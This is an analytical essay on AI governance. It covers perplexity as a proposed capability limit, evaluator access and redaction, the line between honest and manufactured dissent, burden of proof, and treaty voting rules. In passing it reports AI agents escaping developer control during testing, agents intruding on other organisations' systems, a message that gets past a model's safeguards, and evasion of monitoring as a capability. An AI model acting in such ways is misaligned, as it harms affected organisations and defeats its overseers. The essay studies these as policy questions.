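If one number could replace all these judgements, there would be less to dispute. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a candidate on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(probability given to the piece that actually came next), and

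perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. Calculating it doesn't require a human comparison group or a person to mark answers.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but pointed out that companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different material, which makes their scores hard to compare. The sample was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the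 measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted it was.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

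*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. To catch this, an assessor would have to test what the model can do, which would bring back the disputes the single number was meant to avoid. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways.

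In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

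These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan suggested three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan works for a competitor, Anthropic, but he also published its loss figures. Within twelve days of the proposal, both companies had released data they normally keep secret, and outsiders had tested one of the main objections.

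### How AI differs from lead and tobacco

Researchers can gather evidence of danger much faster about an AI model than they could about lead or tobacco. They had to follow smokers for years, and some of the evidence about low levels of lead became available only after children's exposure fell. An evaluator can copy an AI model, freeze it and run the same test hundreds of times under identical conditions, and several evaluators can work at once. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave early access to government institutes in the United States and Britain. In about ten hours, the British testers found a single type of message that could, with repeated tries, get past the model's safeguards.

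Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them, and the developer also holds the logs of what the model has done. This favours delay, since the company that would lose from a finding controls access to the evidence. In the disputes over tobacco and leaded gasoline, anyone could buy the product, and Patterson could collect his own ice from Greenland.

Even evaluators with access may be unable to share what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on the missing evidence. But readers could not check those conclusions, and even the people who saw the redacted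 evidence found much of it open to several plausible interpretations.

Because models change constantly, a developer can also delay by calling any finding obsolete. But newer models are usually more capable, so a finding of danger in an old model should count against its successor until somebody tests the successor. This presumption can be wrong, because newer models are not better at everything. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, did slightly worse than its predecessor on a test of diagnosing OpenAI's own research problems.

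Better models are also harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found in November. Evaluators can mark code automatically, but not judgement, such as choosing a promising line of research. Longer and more open-ended tasks take people more time to set, attempt for comparison and mark. The table's estimates of 12 weeks for new projects and 10 weeks for a human comparison could therefore become too short, even if the models keep getting faster.

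Being able to rerun tests in days helps only an assessor who has the model and the records. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General of California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

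## Telling honest dissent from manufactured doubt

An investigator who asks for records and receives redacted messages will naturally suspect bad faith, and so will a panel facing its sixth objection to the same test. If the panel could reliably tell manufactured objections from honest ones, it could throw out the manufactured ones. Philosophers of science have spent more than a decade looking for a way to tell them apart.

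### Four conditions for harmful dissent

*Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) starts with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offering $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth assessment. It is hard to say what was wrong with the offer, even though it looks like an attempt to buy a conclusion. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and many want fame or money. Competing for fame or money can lead them to try a wider range of approaches. Biddle and Leuschner think people who care only about politics or profit probably do harm inquiry. But some climate sceptics believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove what a scientist's motives are.

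Their own test therefore leaves motive out. It relies on a distinction between *producer risks*, the losses to producers if people wrongly think a product is harmful, and *public risks*, the harm to everyone else if people wrongly think it is safe. Dissent from a conclusion harms inquiry if all of these conditions hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the conclusion is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
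- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- The research avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
- Producer risks and public risks fall largely on different people.

Their example of broken standards is research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies linked low doses to ill effects, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry's studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, which made them less likely to raise a false alarm but much more likely to miss a real danger. This also broke a published standard that toxicologists should choose animals sensitive to the kind of substance they are testing. An AI developer would make a similar choice by testing a model's hacking ability with most of the model's tools switched off.

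A bad paper attacking Einstein's theory of relativity would do little harm, because nobody's profits depend on the theory and physicists would ignore the paper. Climate scientists, however, have had to answer their critics. In 2005 a US congressman who supported the fossil fuel industry demanded that Michael Mann hand over his funding sources, computer code and research history, and Mann had to find a lawyer. In *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, Le Bihan and Amadi argue that skewed research and effective publicity cause the harm, while hidden agendas and high stakes only make it more likely.

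### Why such tests misfire

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think that every test of this kind fails. They point out, as Miller explains in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt that childhood vaccines are safe, are working against the interests of drug companies, so the conditions about producers miss them. Yet about 330,000 people died avoidably after South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took AIDS denial seriously. Biddle and Leuschner can validly reply that their conditions are meant to be sufficient but not necessary, but the test still misses some of the deadliest dissent on record.

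People also disagree about whether a standard has been broken. Mann's best-known graph shows northern hemisphere temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century after centuries of little change. Two critics argued in 2005 that this shape came from the way his team had centred its tree-ring data. Biddle and Leuschner say the critics broke a basic standard by discarding a real pattern as noise. But the two sides disagreed about what counted as noise. In 2006 a National Research Council panel agreed with the critics that Mann's method could bias results, but found that it had little effect on the graph.

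A test based on financial interest would do even worse. Furman's review of de Melo-Martín and Intemann's book *The Fight against Doubt* mentions two people such a test would exclude. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also argue, in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, that targeting dissent is "both misguided and dangerous". An example of the danger is Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. Siegel writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that when he criticized anti-smoking groups for overstating the immediate effects of second-hand smoke on the heart, he was called a traitor and accused of taking tobacco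 money. The organizers of an email list for campaigners expelled him, in what they called a "dictatorial (but perhaps benevolent) decision".

Siegel's accusers guessed at his funding from his conclusion. Such guesses are risky even for tobacco research. In Barnes and Bero's figures, about a quarter (ten of 39) of the reviews that concluded passive smoking was harmless came from authors with no known industry ties.

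Nash's reply, *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, argues that leaving harmful dissent alone is also dangerous and that targeting it is sometimes the best option. Miller tries to defend the idea with three new conditions, any one of which makes dissent inappropriate: it comes from an illegitimate political process, it would distribute risks unjustly, or it uses standards of evidence outside a workable range. His best example concerns an industry researcher who fed ladybirds genetically modified corn. Almost all had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

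The flaw in the seven-day experiment is visible without knowing the researcher's motive. But Miller's condition covers only standards that researchers *knowingly* set to rule out a result, so applying it requires judging motive. His condition about unjust risks is no easier to apply, because people disagree after a crossing finding about precisely whether it is fair to expose the public to some danger so that developers can keep working.

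In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott concludes that such criteria help in egregious cases but not in difficult ones. He gives bisphenol A as an example of a difficult case, though Biddle and Leuschner had treated it as a clear one.

### Testing the conditions on cigarettes and GPT-5.3-Codex

The table applies Biddle and Leuschner's conditions to the cigarette companies' denials and to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy.

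| Condition | Cigarette makers after 1964 | OpenAI in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would do severe harm | Yes, more smokers would die | Unclear, because nobody knew whether the model would sabotage anything |
| The research breaks established standards | Yes, lawyers chose projects with little regard for merit | Impossible to say, because there was no agreed test |
| It avoids producer risks at the public's expense | Yes | Probably, since OpenAI took a lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards |
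| The risks fall on different people | Yes | Mostly |

Miller thinks the cigarette companies met all four conditions from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s. That is too harsh on the early years, when calling the link between smoking and cancer unproven did not violate any established standard. Someone applying the conditions could not have condemned the Frank Statement until years after the companies published it. The conditions also apply only to the research behind an objection, so they would not cover a company that did no bad research but kept quiet about the carcinogens it had found.

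Biddle and Leuschner's conditions can't be used to judge OpenAI because they assume a mature science. They define dissent as an objection to a conclusion, especially a widely held one. There was no widely held conclusion about the model's autonomy, and OpenAI had a stake in the assessment it was making. If AI companies and governments agreed on a test in advance, a later departure from it would be much easier to spot.

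### When the doubters were right

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department thought the aluminium tubes cited as evidence were probably for ordinary rockets. The classified report recorded these disagreements, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped or softened many of them.

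UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. They found no stockpiles, and in 2005 a presidential commission called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements.

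The doubters would have failed any test of motive. Iraq's government, which denied having the weapons, had lied to inspectors for years and would lose power in a war. France and Russia opposed the invasion, and their oil companies had signed or negotiated deals with Iraq. Blix had no such interest, but he asked for months more while Iraq remained under suspicion, as someone playing for time would have. He told the Council that nobody should assume the unaccounted-for weapons still existed, and that nobody could rule it out.

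Biddle and Leuschner's conditions would have cleared the inspectors, who followed their own standards in public. But the conditions apply only to dissenters, so they could not have been used to fault the governments that overstated the prevailing view. Elliott discusses a similar problem called "manufactured consensus", the claim that scientists agree when reasonable opposing views exist.

People can manufacture certainty even when the beliefs behind it are sincere. The 2005 commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Much of the false certainty came from removing the analysts' doubts from the evidence before it was made public, a form of selective sharing that favoured alarm.

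A mistaken halt would do far less harm than a war, and governments could reverse it. But a rival state could use the same method against the joint laboratory. In the earlier example, the model is below the threshold, with a true success rate of 45%. A rival with records of five ten-project runs would have a 78% chance of finding at least one in which the model completed more than half the projects. It could publish that run, say that releasing the others would expose its source, and demand a halt. If the members treated anyone who doubted the evidence as an agent of the laboratory's developers, they would help the rival.

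### The charge that AI companies manufacture alarm

Some critics think that AI companies are exaggerating the danger. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe so that politicians will neglect discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that have already happened. He contrasts them with tobacco executives, who asked for more evidence of present harm. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating their language about extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

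The broken moratorium is weak evidence of insincerity, since a company that stopped alone would have lost ground. The sequence of events in Brussels doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the law either. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned this together. In April 2026 he wrote that they relied more on films than on facts. Three months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies.

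Kayser-Bril's essay objects to a claim of danger, but it would probably be acceptable under Biddle and Leuschner's conditions because he wants stricter rules for the companies. Yet if the danger is real, his doubts could delay a halt as effectively as a developer's doubts could.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes a different accusation. Axios reported in early December 2026 that he had called Amodei's 30 November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. This accusation is easier to check because it concerns the plan's terms. The plan's speed limit of 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals, but it could also make the leader harder to overtake. Legislators can ask whether smaller companies could afford the required audits, and change the plan if not, without judging Amodei's sincerity.

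The blogger Scott Alexander replied to such accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that independent experts are as worried as those at AI companies, that the alleged plots would be foolish, and that the executives were worried before they had companies. Amodei, for example, joined a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander also cites people who were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

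His broadest evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes them as having published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

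Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the wording of an earlier round of the survey encouraged extreme answers. Half of the respondents in that round had given a figure of 5% or more. A different survey asked open questions, and according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, extinction was not the respondents' main worry, and their concerns were more varied and immediate. These results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may still mention deepfakes first.

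The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, but it can't show that the worry is justified or that no company exploits it. Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If that is a reason to discount LeCun's view, it should also be a reason to discount the view of Amodei, whose company is much larger.

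### How far the tobacco comparison holds

AI companies have been more open about the dangers of their products than cigarette makers were. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, notes that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all intruded on other organizations' systems, and links to reports of the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic were among the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. No research director at a cigarette company signed anything similar in the 1950s. Still, a company that discloses some evidence can withhold the rest. Australia, for example, waited 83 days to hear about the Medicare breach.

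The evidence on AI danger also differs in kind from the evidence on smoking. The Surgeon General's 1964 report put the average male smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. Researchers can't make such a comparison for an AI catastrophe because none has occurred. They can observe intrusions, deception and dangerous abilities, but they need further argument to infer a risk of extinction from them.

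Expert opinion on AI danger is far more divided than opinion on smoking was by the mid-1960s. By Alexander's own figures, a large minority of researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, while Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Opinion on policy may be less divided. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That would still leave a large minority who did not, and it would be unreasonable to treat them all as the equivalent of tobacco lobbyists.

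*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts doubts about AI danger by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the doubts are mistaken. It also says it will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later takes the better position that nobody can comment in good faith on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

The comparison with tobacco is strongest on methods and incentives, and much weaker as a guide to who is right. However large the danger turns out to be, a company can profit from a dispute it expects to lose, publicise only favourable results or keep records from the assessor. In Casper and colleagues' guessing game, today's sceptics sound like tobacco lobbyists, but an equally selective game could make today's warnings sound like the speeches about Iraq.

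The comparison also works better for narrow findings than for broad forecasts. Experts who disagree completely about extinction risk can still agree that a model completed 21 of 40 projects. Someone who disputes that count must point to a flaw in the test, and others can check whether the flaw is real.

### Rules that do not depend on motive

Suppose the joint laboratory's members set up a tribunal to punish objections made in bad faith. Of 100 objections, 80 are honest and 20 are manufactured, and the tribunal judges 90% of each group correctly. It punishes 18 manufactured objections and 8 honest ones, so almost a third of the people it punishes are honest. A real tribunal would probably do worse. Proving intent to deceive in the American tobacco case required decades of internal documents, but the members need an answer within weeks.

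The threat of punishment would also deter honest critics more than a company seeking delay. Under the earlier figures, a nine-month review is worth $360 million to the company and costs it $30 million. Even with a 90% chance of a $200 million fine, the company comes out $150 million ahead on average. The chief engineer who noticed the eight leaked projects gains nothing by reporting them. A 10% chance of a ruined career might be enough to keep the engineer quiet, and the panel would never learn that its test was flawed.

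A better rule would treat an objection the same way whoever makes it. If someone shows that projects have leaked, the panel replaces them and reruns the test within three weeks, with training suspended. This gives an honest engineer a proper answer without letting a company that is trying to delay keep training in the meantime. If a rival state alleges a crossing, which may be a false alarm, the panel runs all forty projects itself, and only the panel's result can suspend training.

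Such a rule has drawbacks. The panel will sometimes take three weeks to examine an objection that everyone suspects is cynical, and some honest objections will need longer. Members can still require people to disclose their interests, and can punish acts they can prove, such as falsifying a result or deleting a required test log. An engineer who reports a leaked project has done neither, so the panel doesn't need to ask why the engineer spoke up.

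## Rules on the burden of proof, deadlines and votes

Procedural rules can limit delay without anyone having to judge an objector's motives. They can settle in advance who loses if a question stays open, how long each step may take, how many votes can stop a finding, and when the losing side may try again. Laws and treaties on chemicals, weapons, trade and AI contain rules of all these kinds. Some have worked, some have never been tested, and others had gaps that companies or governments found.

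### Who loses if the question stays open

Suppose the joint laboratory's panel puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 40%. Training continues if the charter requires the panel to be at least 95% sure of danger before stopping it, but stops if the charter requires the panel to be at least 95% sure of safety before allowing it. The two rules give opposite results for any estimate between 5% and 95%, so over most of the range the outcome depends more on the burden of proof than on the evidence.

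The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, puts the burden of proof on companies. Its Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars them from making or importing a tonne or more of a substance a year until they have registered it with a file of safety data. Before REACH took effect in 2007, companies could go on selling roughly 100,000 older substances unless regulators found a problem. Regulators had picked only 141 of those for full assessment, and they had little evidence about a substance if the company selling it had run no tests.

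In practice the rule is weaker than its heading suggests. Makers of existing substances had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register them, depending mainly on the quantity. The EU's chemicals agency has three weeks to check that a new file is complete, but it doesn't judge the quality of the data at that stage. If it raises no objection in that time, the company can start selling. The agency later found that most of the files it examined closely lacked important safety information, although it had picked many of them because they looked weak. Companies can usually keep selling while they fill the gaps. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could submit a long file of poor tests and keep selling its product.

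The EU's AI Act puts a lighter burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society, if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows that that month's amendments kept the main procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

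A developer therefore has to show at the start that the danger is absent, not merely uncertain. The amount of computing is harder to dispute than a test score, but it is a crude guide to danger, and a developer might train a dangerous model with less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Commission can deal with that by designating smaller models itself. A bigger gap is that the Commission's summary of the article mentions no deadline for the Commission to reply. Classification also requires developers to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a halt, so they have had less reason to fight it than they would have to fight a crossing finding.

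### The bill that put the burden on the government

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill put the burden of proof on the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to prove to a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

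The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how much blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

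Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California law, and CSIS reports that all the US bills it compared set a similar bar for catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" raised the burden of proof much more than these figures did. The joint laboratory's panel can show that a model completed 21 of 40 research projects, but not that a disaster is about to happen, and a capability threshold is meant to trigger action before anyone can show that. Hashim does credit the draft with separate provisions on containment failures and automated AI research.

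A developer facing such a bill could accept every test result and argue only that the harm was not imminent, so it would not need to manufacture much doubt.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with advanced AI might be irreversible. He added that even the workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case, through a formal process that developers can quickly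 challenge.

The fear of abuse is reasonable too. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) argues that the Trump administration had already made "arbitrary, secretive judgment calls" to block AI models, including Anthropic's, after Anthropic disagreed with the administration over the use of its technology. If a rule makes it easy to halt a dangerous model, an administration can also easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei's November plan would let the government block both releases and internal training if the risk was "unacceptable". Reason notes that he did not define the word but asked for a well-defined administrative process.

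American constitutional law may also limit how far Congress can shift the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court promptly and prove the case there. If courts treated AI models as speech, an agency that blocked one might have to do the same.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published four months before the leak, lists a compromise among its options. An agency facing an imminent catastrophic risk could provisionally block a model, but the block would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would allow fast action and limit abuse, but it would also give the developer a reason to prolong the court case until the block expired. If the block instead lasted until the court ruled, the agency would have a reason to prolong the case, so either version would need a deadline for the court.

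### Approval before release and withdrawal after it

Regulators can put the burden of proof on a company before it releases a product, then bear it themselves afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) shows why a regulator who cares only about the public might want different standards before and after release.

In their model a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, a firm can pay for tests. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but the public suffers if the product is bad. The regulator tracks the probability q that the product is good and uses three cut-offs:

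- Abandon testing if q falls to a low level, s.
- Release the product if q rises to a high level, S.
- Withdraw a released product if q falls to a level z, which lies between s and S.

Suppose a good product brings society a benefit of 1 a year and a bad one does harm of 3. On average, the product does more good than harm only if q, the probability that it is good, is above 75%. But the regulator shouldn't withdraw it as soon as q drops below 75%, because leaving it on sale will produce more evidence, which may show that it is good. In the model, the withdrawal threshold z is 60% at one slow rate of learning. If evidence arrived about six times as fast, z would be about 38%, so the regulator would leave the product on sale even when it was probably bad.

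That is a reasonable argument for requiring more proof of danger after release than before it. But it assumes that the harm stops when the regulator withdraws the product. Nobody can withdraw an AI model after somebody has copied it, and a catastrophe doesn't end when the AI model goes offline. The mathematical model also assumes that all the evidence is public and undisputed. If a company can delay a withdrawal by nine months, a regulator who waits for q to fall to 38% has waited too long.

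An unregulated firm in this model releases its product immediately and never withdraws it. It earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so it has no use for evidence. Henry and colleagues assume equal earnings partly because customers may be unable to interpret technical information. AI companies have more to lose from a bad product than the model assumes, including their reputations, but they would not bear all the harm from a catastrophe.

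Supporters of lighter rules can also cite the model. If a good product would bring large benefits that the firm cannot charge for, a strict approval standard may discourage the firm from paying for tests. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal. They give a vaccine during a pandemic as an example, and an AI system that speeds up medical research might be another.

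The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the burden of proof moves. Henry and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the airliner after less than two years of tests, whereas a new drug takes an average of twelve years from early testing to approval. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Two days after the second crash, when Chinese and European regulators had already grounded the plane, the FAA said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the plane the next day, after new evidence linked the two crashes. Boeing then had to show that it had fixed the plane, which took 20 months.

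The agency could fairly say that it was waiting for data, but it was asking for evidence that the plane was unsafe. The Chinese regulator had seen much the same facts and treated two similar crashes as enough to require evidence that the plane was safe.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

A deadline limits delay only if the rules settle what happens when it passes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council (31 of its 41 members) agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

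The inspected government can bargain over how much the inspectors see, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspectors who reached Douma two weeks after the 2018 attack were on a different kind of mission, which had no such deadline.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, unlike the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead only if enough members vote for it. When a member suspects a secret nuclear explosion and asks for an inspection, a 51-member council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 must vote in favour. If 25 vote for the inspection, 10 vote against and 16 abstain, it does not go ahead. A government can therefore block an inspection by persuading enough other members to abstain. Under the chemical weapons rule, the same votes would fall far short of stopping an inspection.

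After the nuclear council has approved an inspection, the inspectors report within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of all the members votes within 72 hours to end it. This is a sensible compromise because starting an intrusive inspection requires broad support, but an embarrassed government can't end one just by keeping the council from agreeing.

Neither procedure has a record to judge it by. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even during the long dispute over Syria, so the twelve-hour rule could fail the first time anyone relies on it. The lack of requests also shows that a rule against blocking inspections does not help if no government is willing to make the accusation. A government that asked for an inspection would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a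 request in return. The nuclear treaty has never taken effect, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification.

Both treaties' rules concern whether to look for evidence. Looking by default is easier to agree to than halting by default. The joint laboratory could borrow the chemical weapons rule for a retest without much controversy, since a retest does little harm if the suspicion proves wrong.

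### Deadlines that people miss or move

In 1973, a federal appeals court gave the EPA 30 days to decide about leaded gasoline, and the agency met the deadline because a court could enforce it. Many deadlines have no one to enforce them. The World Trade Organization's rules gave its appeal judges at most 90 days for each case, but in the 2010s they often took longer, and the disputes stayed unresolved until they ruled.

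Legislators can also change deadlines. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone parts of the AI Act, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The change became law in July as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The stated reason was that the necessary standards and support were not ready, which is fair, because companies can't follow a rule properly if nobody has worked out how to check compliance. But companies that oppose a rule also gain when standards are late, and such companies often sit on the committees that write the standards.

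The joint laboratory's founders could protect a deadline by specifying what happens if it is missed. For example, the panel's finding could stand if the council has not voted by a certain day. Members who wanted more time would then have to win a vote to get it.

### How governments defeated reverse consensus

The World Trade Organization probably has the strongest default of any major treaty system. Before 1995, when a panel of trade experts ruled that a government had broken the rules, the ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, including the loser, which often refused. Governments then adopted *reverse consensus*, a voting rule under which a ruling stands unless all members agree to reject it. The winning government would have to vote against its own victory, so in practice nobody can block a ruling by voting.

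For more than twenty years the rule worked as its designers intended, and members never agreed to reject a ruling. But a losing government could appeal, and the panel's ruling could not take effect until the appeal was over. Appeals went to a body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. Members appointed these judges by ordinary consensus, so any one member could block an appointment.

The United States objected to the reappointment of one judge on the World Trade Organization's appeals body in 2016 and blocked all new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a case. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing it. Indonesia, for example, appealed in December 2022 after a panel found that its ban on exporting nickel ore broke trade rules. Governments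 have used this route in more than twenty cases.

American officials had real complaints. They argued that the judges missed deadlines, ruled on questions nobody had asked and treated their own past decisions as binding. Other governments shared some of these concerns. But the blockage fixed none of these problems, and it protected every government that lost a case, whatever the merits.

In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a temporary system in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participating governments. The system works for those governments, but the United States and Indonesia have not joined, and a government that expects to lose has little reason to join.

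The joint laboratory's founders could make the same mistake. Suppose its charter lets a crossing finding stand unless all twelve member states reject it, allows an appeal to a tribunal, and requires all twelve to approve the tribunal's judges. One member could then suspend every finding by vetoing the judges. To prevent this, the founders could let judges stay on until members agree on replacements, or have a finding take effect if the tribunal has not ruled within a fixed time.

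### How many votes should it take?

Reverse consensus also has a drawback when the assessor is wrong. The table compares four voting rules for the twelve members. Each member independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound finding and a 90% chance of objecting to a faulty one. In the middle column, six members object whatever the evidence shows.

| Rule | Sound finding blocked | Sound finding blocked if six members always object | Faulty finding blocked |
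|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve must accept the finding | 72% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Seven must accept it | under 0.1% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Nine must vote to reject it | under 0.1% | 1.6% | 97% |
| All twelve must vote to reject it | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 28% |

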